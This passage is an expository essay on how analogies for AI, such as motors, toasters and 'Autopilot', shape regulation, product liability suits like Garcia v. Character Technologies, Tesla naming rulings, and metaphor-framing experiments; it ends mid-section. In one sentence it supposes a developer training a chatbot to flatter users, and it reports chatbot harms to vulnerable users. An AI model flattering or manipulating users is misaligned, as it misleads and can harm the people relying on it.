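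Ng's comparison works well for many everyday risks. A 1% error rate may be acceptable in a model that recommends films but not in one that recommends doses of medicine, and a pharmacy knows more about what is acceptable for doses than the model's developer does. The comparison works less well for deliberate misuse. A regulator can inspect a blender factory, but a terrorist will not submit a bioweapon for approval, so the developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the harm. A motor also supplies only power, while a model may supply some of the knowledge that a weapon-maker lacks. Ng replies that laboratory work would remain very difficult even with AI's advice. That depends on how capable AI is, so the motor comparison can't settle it, and the claim needs rechecking as models improve.

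Boilers are a partial counterexample to the rule that governments should regulate only applications. The 1852 act took some account of use, since its new inspections covered only boats that carried passengers. But on those boats it capped the pressure itself, which made sense because pressure bursts boilers. The dispute over SB 1047 was partly about whether training computation resembles pressure or horsepower. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so it is some guide to danger, but one that goes out of date. Analysts projected that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Since the bill covered only models that exceeded thresholds for both computation and cost, models as powerful as those it first covered would gradually have escaped it.

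Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second reason is close to Ng's position, though the message doesn't mention motors or blenders. The first conflicts with that position, since a regulator worried about dangerous small models might want to cover more of them.

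Ng supported some regulation of AI companies. He proposed stricter rules for applications with more users, arguing that a chatbot with 100 million users poses far more risk than a research project with 100. He also wanted the law to make large companies disclose more about their systems. ChatGPT would come under these rules because so many people use it, regardless of how much computation went into training it.

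### What product liability requires

A motor's manufacturer isn't liable for every bomb that contains one of its motors, but it may well be liable if a motor overheats and sets a kitchen on fire. Product liability law distinguishes harm from a defective product from harm that someone has caused with a sound one. American law recognises three main kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a toaster with a loose wire. This category rarely fits a language model, because every copy has the same weights.
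- A design defect affects every unit. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends children's doses without any check against a dosing table, a court might find its design defective even though the software runs exactly as intended.
- A failure to warn means that the seller did not give adequate instructions or warnings about a danger that users might not recognise. A warning doesn't usually excuse a danger that the manufacturer could reasonably have designed out.

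Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, courts compare the product's risks with the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, Adam Raine's parents rely on the first test in their suit against OpenAI.

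Everyday analogies could matter legally under the consumer test. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as autocomplete expects it to be wrong fairly often, while someone who has heard it described as an expert expects much better. If the chatbot gave both of them the same wrong dose, it could fall below the second person's expectations but not the first's. A company that advertises its chatbot as an expert may find it harder to argue in court that everybody knew it was unreliable.

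Negligence concerns the company's conduct rather than the condition of the product. A well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand treats leaving out a precaution as careless if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a filter that passes dosing questions to a pharmacist costs $20,000 a year. Without it, the pharmacy has a 10% chance each year of an injury causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, more than the filter's cost, so leaving out the filter would be negligent. If the filter cost $200,000 a year, leaving it out would not be negligent under the formula.

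Strict liability requires proof only that a defect caused the injury, so it matters most when the company did everything a reasonable developer would do and the product was still defective. In practice, the difference from negligence is smaller, because the second design test also weighs risks against costs. A family may still have to show that a safer design was possible, which is hard when even the developer can't fully explain how its model works.

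### Garcia v. Character Technologies

All of this applies only if a chatbot is a product. The leading American ruling on that question comes from a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, one of the parents who testified in the Senate. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at 14. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google for strict product liability and negligence, among other claims, according to The Dispatch.

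George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the defendants' two main arguments. The first was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars claims over harmful speech, as courts had held in earlier suits about music, films and video games. The second was that product liability doesn't apply to "a service like C.AI or to intangible content and ideas". Blumenthal's toaster comparison responded to the second argument.

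In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to go ahead. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design. According to the lawyers Berbari and Laws, Garcia could sue over the app's failure to confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, but could not bring a product liability claim over the characters' remarks. Conway also declined to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds at that early stage.

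The ruling is directly relevant to Ng's comparison of AI to a motor. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and infrastructure that Character.AI depended on. Mondaq's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports that the court concluded Google could be liable as the manufacturer of a component part. So even if a language model is like a motor inside another company's appliance, the model's maker can't assume that only the appliance's maker will be liable.

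The distinction between design and content could decide the case of the father who received the wrong dose. A complaint about the chatbot's sentence might fail because the sentence is content. He would have a better chance arguing that the pharmacy's system had no filter, dosing table or route to a pharmacist. The distinction fits how such systems work, since a company can't foresee every sentence but can decide which safeguards to build. It is not always clear, though. If a developer trains a model to flatter people, the flattery is both a result of the design and part of the content.

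Lawyers and scholars disagree about when AI should count as a product. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, courts ask whether a design behaves like something that product liability law already regulates. An article in Lawfare focuses instead on how much harm a system could do, and argues that the massive scale of AI's possible harms justifies calling it a product. That test would cover a chatbot's false information as well as its design, but scale alone is an odd basis for the category, since a newspaper's false reporting can mislead millions of people without counting as a product.

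No jury heard Garcia's case. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle it, along with suits by other families. Conway's ruling decided only that Garcia's claims could proceed, and no appeals court reviewed it.

### The AI LEAD Act and New Jersey's bill

Two weeks after the Senate hearing, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims over them in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley points out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asks why AI should be different. The Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, says product liability and consumer protection laws already cover everything "from car brakes to aspirin".

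These comparisons are a fair argument for letting people sue, but they omit that toys, brakes and aspirin are safe partly because they have to meet safety rules before anyone is hurt. A liability law works mainly through the fear of paying damages, as Durbin said at the hearing, "if you put a price on this conduct, it'll change." Vered Horesh of the AI company Bria, which endorsed the bill, said its greatest value would come from clear standards for responsible development rather than from punishment afterwards.

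The bill has not become law. In August 2026, The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* reported that injured people still usually had to fit their claims into older negligence and product liability law.

A similar bill in New Jersey, Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would make chatbot providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill would also give providers a duty to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user". Read literally, that duty is stricter than the one on toaster manufacturers, who are liable only for injuries that a defect causes. The bill follows a model law by three advocacy groups that treats chatbots as products, not people. It was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

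### Two European directives

The European Union has already made the change that the AI LEAD Act's sponsors want. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. The 1985 directive continues to apply to products already on the market by then.

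Liability under both directives is strict, but an injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. The revised directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Companies can also be liable for defects caused by updates or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A developer that keeps control of a chatbot after selling it therefore has continuing responsibilities that a toaster manufacturer mostly does not have.

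The directive draws a similar line between design and content. Its preamble says that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books as an example. A court will have to decide whether a wrong dose from a chatbot is information, like a misprint in an e-book, or evidence of defective software. The directive covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data. It would not have helped Jake Moffatt, who lost only money when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed him about a fare.

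In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have dealt with some of the remaining cases by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. People whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, such as applicants whom a hiring system has unfairly rejected, still have to rely on other European rules or on national laws, which differ between member states.

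## Driver assistance sold as "Autopilot"

Comparisons of AI to a toaster or an intern usually appear in speeches or articles that few users see, but Tesla put a comparison in a product's name. In October 2015 it released Autopilot, software that steers a car within its lane and controls its speed. Anyone who calls the system by its name uses a word from aviation. Someone who believes that an autopilot flies a plane by itself may infer that the car drives itself, that it rarely fails, and that the manufacturer is to blame if it crashes. Researchers have surveyed drivers about what the name suggests, and authorities and courts in Germany and California have ruled on whether Tesla may use it.

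### What an autopilot leaves to the pilot

A simple aircraft autopilot holds a heading and an altitude. An airliner's autopilot can follow a whole route and land the plane at suitably equipped airports. The pilots still choose and enter the route, talk to air traffic control, and watch the instruments and the weather. They take over if the autopilot disconnects or does something they didn't intend, and the captain is responsible for the flight throughout.

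Tesla's system also needed a supervisor. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car needs no driver. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so it controlled both steering and speed, but the driver had to watch the road and stay ready to act. Tesla called the steering function a "hands-on feature" in its manual. The car warned drivers when it didn't detect their hands on the wheel, and if they stayed inattentive, it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

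A person who knows what pilots do could therefore infer correctly that the driver stays in charge. Campaigners complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that consumers had heard Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, compare the system to aircraft autopilots (Consumer Watchdog, 2019). That comparison would do less harm if everyone understood aircraft autopilots, because the worst inferences, such as that a driver can nap, depend on a mistaken idea of flying.

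But the name can mislead even drivers who understand how autopilot works in a plane. Pilots routinely take their hands off the controls while the autopilot is on, which Tesla told drivers not to do. Pilots at cruising altitude also tend to have more time to deal with a problem, since air traffic controllers keep other planes well away. A car at 62 miles per hour covers about 90 feet every second, so its driver may have only a few seconds to notice that it isn't braking for a stopped truck.

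### A survey of five names

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, tested what the name conveys to people who know nothing else about the system. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, describes a telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers in 2018. Each driver answered questions about two of five product names, chosen at random, so about 800 people considered each name. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the interviewers didn't mention the carmakers or describe the systems, all of which were at Level 2. They asked whether particular behaviours would be safe while the system was on. These are some of the results in Teoh's *Driving Automation Research Program* (2019):

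| Name (carmaker) | Hands off the wheel is safe | Looking at scenery is safe | Texting is safe | Taking a nap is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 48% | 36% | 16% | 6% |
| ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | 33% | 32% | 9% | 3% |
| Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | 27% | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | 27% | 29% | 9% | 3% |
| Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) | 21% | 25% | 9% | 3% |

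On the question about hands, Autopilot was 15 percentage points ahead of the next name. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. The gap was much smaller for looking at scenery, and Autopilot and Super Cruise tied at 37% for keeping a foot away from the pedals.

People can also infer too little from a name. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* explains that Cadillac designed Super Cruise to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods while a camera checked that they were looking at the road. Only 27% of people asked about Super Cruise thought taking their hands off the wheel was safe, compared with 48% of those asked about Autopilot, whose maker prohibited it.

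Tesla objected that the survey didn't represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot. A spokeswoman added that if IIHS opposes the name "Autopilot", it is presumably "equally opposed to the name 'Automobile'" (Sumagaysay, 2019, *Study*). The joke has a serious point, since a name can lose its literal meaning once people are familiar with the product, and nobody now expects an automobile to drive itself. But the survey suggests that this had not yet happened to "Autopilot" for the general public.

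Tesla was right about the respondents. Few had crash-avoidance technology in their own cars, and fewer still had driven a car with a Level 2 system. IIHS replied that it wanted to know what the names suggest to the public. That aim is reasonable because people hear a product's name before they read its manual, and some who borrow or rent a car may never read the manual.

The survey can't separate the effect of the comparison with aircraft from other influences. Autopilot was famous by 2018, so respondents may have been thinking of news stories about Tesla even though the interviewers didn't mention the company. ProPilot Assist, the only other name containing "pilot", came second on the question about hands, which fits the aviation explanation, but five names are too few to show the effect of one word. Teoh also doesn't report what respondents thought an aircraft autopilot does, so his results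 can't establish that the name misleads mainly people who misunderstand flying, though that is plausible.

### From beliefs to driving

IIHS acknowledged that thinking something is safe is different from doing it, but several crashes show that some drivers did let go of the wheel. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal investigators preliminarily found that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel. The same was true of two earlier fatal crashes. We can't tell from these cases why the drivers let go. After the first death, in 2016, the driver's family said he had known that his car was not autonomous.

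IIHS researchers later observed people driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a similar system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving without the system. The system's name did not change during that month, so it can't explain the change in behaviour. Drivers have a reason to relax when a system works well for weeks, even if they have read every warning.

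Other drivers ignore the rules deliberately. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study, several Tesla owners describe fixing weights to the steering wheel so that the car would wrongly detect their hands on it. They evidently knew that Tesla wanted their hands on the wheel, so they would have learned nothing new from a more modest name. Another owner rarely held the wheel because "I know that it's safe". A name could encourage that belief about reliability, but so could months of uneventful driving.

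*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed drivers of Level 2 cars online. When asked whether they monitored the car most of the time, drivers averaged 4.34 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they also reported texting, eating and looking at the landscape more often than when they drove manually. These self-reports probably understate bad habits. To measure how much a name alone affects driving, researchers would have to give similar drivers the same system under different names, and none of these studies did that.

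### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, varied the wording experimentally, though they tested adjectives rather than a product name. They assigned 478 online participants to read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". All participants then judged three short scenarios about AI in cars and answered a questionnaire about accepting the technology, including how easy it seemed to use and how much they trusted it. The researchers had predicted that the label would affect how much participants blamed the AI.

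The label did not significantly change how people judged the scenarios. However, people who had read about "trustworthy" AI expected it to be easier to use and trusted it more in the way people trust one another, especially to have good intentions. This makes sense because "trustworthy" describes people as well as machines.

These findings are compatible with Teoh's. His respondents had only a name to judge by, while Dorsch and Deroy's participants could use the details of each scenario. "Autopilot" also suggests who does the driving, and so whether the driver needs to hold the wheel, whereas "trustworthy" and "reliable" are general praise. Because every participant saw one of those two words, the experiment can't show whether either makes people more trusting than no label at all.

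### The Munich ruling and its reversal

The Wettbewerbszentrale, a German association that polices unfair competition, sued Tesla's German subsidiary in 2019. On 14 July 2020 a regional court in Munich agreed that Tesla's advertising was misleading. DW's *German court bans Tesla self-driving car adverts* (2020) reports that the court barred Tesla from advertising its cars with phrases such as "full potential for autonomous driving" and "autopilot inclusive". The judges thought an average buyer might believe that the car could drive without human intervention and that German law now allowed this.

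This ruling never took effect, though people still cite it as a German ban on the name. Tesla appealed and, according to the German trade paper Automobilwoche, kept using "Autopilot" in the meantime. The higher court in Munich then decided mostly in Tesla's favour. According to electrive's *Autopilot doesn’t keep quite what it promises in Germany* (2022), Tesla lost on only one point and has to be more careful in how it refers to features its cars don't yet have. That decision is final, so Tesla may use the name in Germany.

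### California's case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021. None of Tesla's cars could drive themselves, and the DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", a more advanced option, and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

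In 2023, Tesla argued that it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval" because the department had known about both names for years and had never objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also argued that the state's advertising rules restricted truthful speech protected by the US Constitution. The DMV's delay in objecting may have been unfair to Tesla, but it doesn't show that buyers understood the names.

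An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found that both names were misleading and broke state law. The judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026), but that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false", according to another Electrek article. The distinction fits the aviation comparison, because "Autopilot" can accurately describe a machine that a human supervises, while a car that needs constant supervision is not fully self-driving in any ordinary sense.

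The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot" before the sales suspension began (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

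Tesla complied, and on 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend either licence (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Carscoops (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued Autopilot itself, not only the name, in the United States and Canada. As a result, nobody can test whether American drivers would have treated the same system more carefully under another name.

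Four days before the DMV's announcement, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding. It argued that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser and had not proved that Tesla's product names misled consumers (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*). In Teoh's survey, nearly half of the drivers drew an unsafe conclusion from the word "Autopilot" alone, but this doesn't settle the argument, because Tesla's customers also received the company's warnings.

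### The name in crash lawsuits

Families of crash victims have also used the name as evidence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Model S, with Autopilot on, went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put the total damages at $329 million and held Tesla liable for about $243 million of that.

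The jury blamed McGee more than Tesla. Tesla owed a third of the $129 million in compensation, or about $42.5 million. The rest of the total was $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla alone owed.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main criticisms of the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they paid attention. The plaintiffs' lawyers also argued that the name "Autopilot" gave a false impression, but the verdict did not depend on that argument. A company could correct both design faults with ordinary software or better sensors, but not by changing the name.

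It also mattered that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, because in most American states a driver whom a jury found mainly at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. A driver misled by a product's name therefore has limited recourse in court if the jury thinks he should have known better. Tesla's position that the driver's negligence caused the crash is consistent with an accurate understanding of aviation, in which the captain is responsible for the flight.

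Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, partly because its lawyers thought references to Musk had misled the jury (Condon, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Bloom refused, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court, where business groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

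A California case came closer to a trial about the name. In February 2023, Genesis Mendoza's Model S hit a parked fire truck at about 70 miles per hour with Autopilot on, killing him and seriously injuring his brother Caleb. The family alleged that the name and Musk's public statements, including that Autopilot was probably better than a human driver, had misled customers about what the system could do. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their claim that Tesla had concealed facts but allowed their fraudulent misrepresentation claim to continue. He also called the name itself misleading, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026).

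No jury decided whether the name had influenced Mendoza, because Tesla settled the case on confidential terms in September 2026, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. Tesla had already settled at least four other Autopilot cases in the months after the Florida verdict.

Plaintiffs who sue over advertising usually have to show that they saw it. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla buyers because they had not proved that all of them saw the same statement on its website about the cars' self-driving hardware (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). A claim about a product's name might avoid this problem, since few people buy a feature without learning its name, but buyers could still have understood it differently.

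## Experiments on whether wording changes beliefs about AI

An analogy can change what people believe about AI or reflect what they already believe. Someone who calls a chatbot a friend may trust it because of that comparison, or may have chosen the comparison because she already trusted it. To find out whether wording changes beliefs, researchers randomly assign people to read the same facts in different words, so that the groups differ, on average, only in what they read. If the groups' answers to questions about AI then differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

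### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood. The others read the same crime figures, but crime was described as a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

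In a second experiment, conducted online, the two reports differed by a single word ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus"), and the gap was almost as large. In a third, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, and the gap disappeared. This fits Gentner's theory that listeners carry relations over from the source of an analogy to its target, since thinking about beasts or viruses had no effect unless the report applied the word to crime.

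The position of the metaphor also mattered. When people could choose one aspect of Addison to investigate, 40% of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When the researchers moved the metaphor from the first sentence to the last, the figures were 31% and 36%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by affecting how people interpret what they read next. If that is also true of AI, calling a chatbot "autocomplete" should influence someone who has heard nothing else about chatbots more than someone who has used one for a year.

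Only 3% of the students picked out the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the crime statistics. A follow-up paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), reported that the metaphor's effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies instead of thinking of their own.

A standard measure of the size of such effects is Cohen's w:

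w = √(χ² / N)

The effect size w is √(χ²/N), where N is the number of answers and χ² measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the metaphor made no difference. By convention, a w of 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. For the students, w is √(13.94/455), or about 0.18.

### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the experiment four times in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem") to show whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced people. They also wrote versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could have reinforced either metaphor. In the first two experiments, people ranked five policies before and after reading.

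The metaphors had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. Steen and colleagues analysed responses from only about 250 people in each of the first three, which gave each little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, so they analysed responses from 1,026 people in the last. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the average was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem".

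People moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they read. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues took this to mean that reading about the subject matters more than the metaphor. However, the question before the text was about America's ten largest cities and the one after it was about Addison, so part of the shift may come from the change of city.

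Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and combined the relevant part of Steen's last experiment with a new one of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group preferred enforcement. Under the old classification, the virus group had seemed slightly more likely to prefer enforcement, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

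Reclassifying an answer after the results are in gives researchers room to find what they expect, even when they have a good reason, as here. Their last experiment is therefore more convincing, because it offered only street patrols and school reform. Patrols won 61% of the beast group and 53% of the virus group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. The table shows how many people preferred enforcement in the main comparisons:

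| Experiment | Answers compared | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical words | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one metaphorical word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, word seen before the report but not in it | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 2014, Steen's largest experiment (first choices) | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The effect in the last row, with a w of 0.09, is about half the size of the original. In 2015 the metaphor made a difference of 8 percentage points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22, although Thibodeau and Boroditsky had said in 2011 that a single metaphor could divide people more than party politics does. Most likely, such metaphors can shift opinion by a few points, and an experiment needs many hundreds of people to detect the shift.

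### Other evidence from politics and genetics

One famous experiment is a weak basis for conclusions about metaphor in general. In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They looked for experiments on political opinion from 2000 to 2017, including dissertations and conference papers, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. They accepted only experiments that included a non-metaphorical text, so Steen's four qualified but the 2011 crime experiments did not. Earlier reviews had found metaphorical messages more persuasive than literal ones.

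Brugman and her co-authors distinguish metaphorical words from metaphorical ideas. A journalist can write that two candidates are "neck and neck", or can treat the election as a race without using such a phrase, by reporting only who is ahead in the polls. Similarly, a company that tells its staff to give a chatbot easy tasks first and have a senior colleague approve its work is treating it as an intern, even if nobody uses the word. An experiment that changes only the words may therefore miss part of an analogy's influence.

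Science writers have had a similar argument about genes. Critics of the phrase "genetic blueprint" feared it would make people think genes fix a person's future, because a builder has to follow a blueprint exactly. Some preferred "recipe", since a cook can vary the ingredients and the result also depends on the oven. Celeste Condit, who studies science communication, asked readers what they took "blueprint" to mean and reported in 1999 that many did not interpret it as the critics had feared. A blueprint is also a plan that people can revise. She and her colleagues later studied both metaphors and argued that context determines which of a metaphor's possible meanings a reader uses.

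Condit's findings suggest that an analogy's effect can't be predicted from its logic alone. A lawyer who has supervised interns may take "intern" to imply regular checking, but a former intern whose work nobody read may not.

### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected the comparisons people make for themselves. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain why. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they had nearly 11,800 metaphors. Software grouped similar ones, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors, of which these were the most common:

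| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or engine | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Less common |
| Assistant | 8% | More common |
| Robot | 8% | More common |
| Computer | 7% | Less common |

Autocomplete, parrots and bugs are not among the 20, though some answers came close, such as one about a computer "predicting the next word". Interns would probably fall under "assistant". So the comparisons experts argue about may not be the ones most people use.

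Some answers included an estimate of reliability. One person compared AI to an uncle who is "right 50% of time", and another to an assistant who gets tasks right "most of the time". Both compare AI to a person, but they imply different error rates.

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor automatically. To judge whether it was human-like, they had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. Other software measured how close each answer was in meaning to lists of words for warmth and competence. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and the average warmth score rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%.

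The warmth scores are a rough guide to what people felt. The software gave positive scores to "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears", and a negative score to a comparison with a "forever friend". Such mistakes may partly cancel out in averages over thousands of answers.

### Why the link with trust does not show a cause

After giving their metaphor, people answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Cheng and colleagues then tested how well they could predict the answers. They report an r² of 0.21 for trust and 0.18 for willingness to use AI. An r² of 0 means that the prediction is no better than guessing the average for everybody, and 1 means that it is perfect:

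r² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction) / (squared errors when guessing the average)

The figure of 0.21 includes more than the influence of metaphors. It also includes age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI tools, which alone account for 0.12. Adding the 20 metaphors raised the figure by 0.03, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it by another 0.06. For willingness to use AI, the same two steps added 0.02 and 0.05. Even the full model left about four fifths of the differences in trust unexplained.

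Even a much stronger link would not show that metaphors cause trust. People who already trust AI may choose warmer comparisons, or a good experience could produce both the trust and the warm comparison. For example, someone who gets help from a chatbot with a difficult letter may afterwards trust it more and compare it to a helpful friend. The statistical model controls for how often people use AI, but not for how well it has worked for them.

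Another problem is that everyone gave a metaphor before answering the other questions, so a person who had just written "thief" might have reported less trust than she would have otherwise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't establish causation from their data. The monthly figures can't establish it either, because each month's sample consisted of different people and many things changed between 2023 and 2024, including the chatbots.

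### The same articles with and without human-like wording

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to show whether anthropomorphic language causes people to see AI differently. Such language attributes human traits or abilities to a machine. Critics have long argued that it makes people overestimate AI and blame it instead of its makers.

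The researchers took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. They edited each article into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". For the second version, the researchers replaced verbs such as "think" with more mechanical ones and rewrote sentences to describe people using the AI rather than the AI acting by itself.

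The participants were Americans without a background in computer science. Each read seven or eight pages and answered nine questions about them, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right. Of the 815 people who remained, 718 had read one of the edited versions. The other 97 had read openly alarming articles about AI, which the researchers included to check that one reading session could change anyone's mind.

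Everyone answered questions before and after reading. In some, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI itself by responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Others asked how far testing can prevent harm from AI, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. The researchers compared how much the answers changed in each group:

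effect of wording = (average change with human-like wording) − (average change with plain wording)

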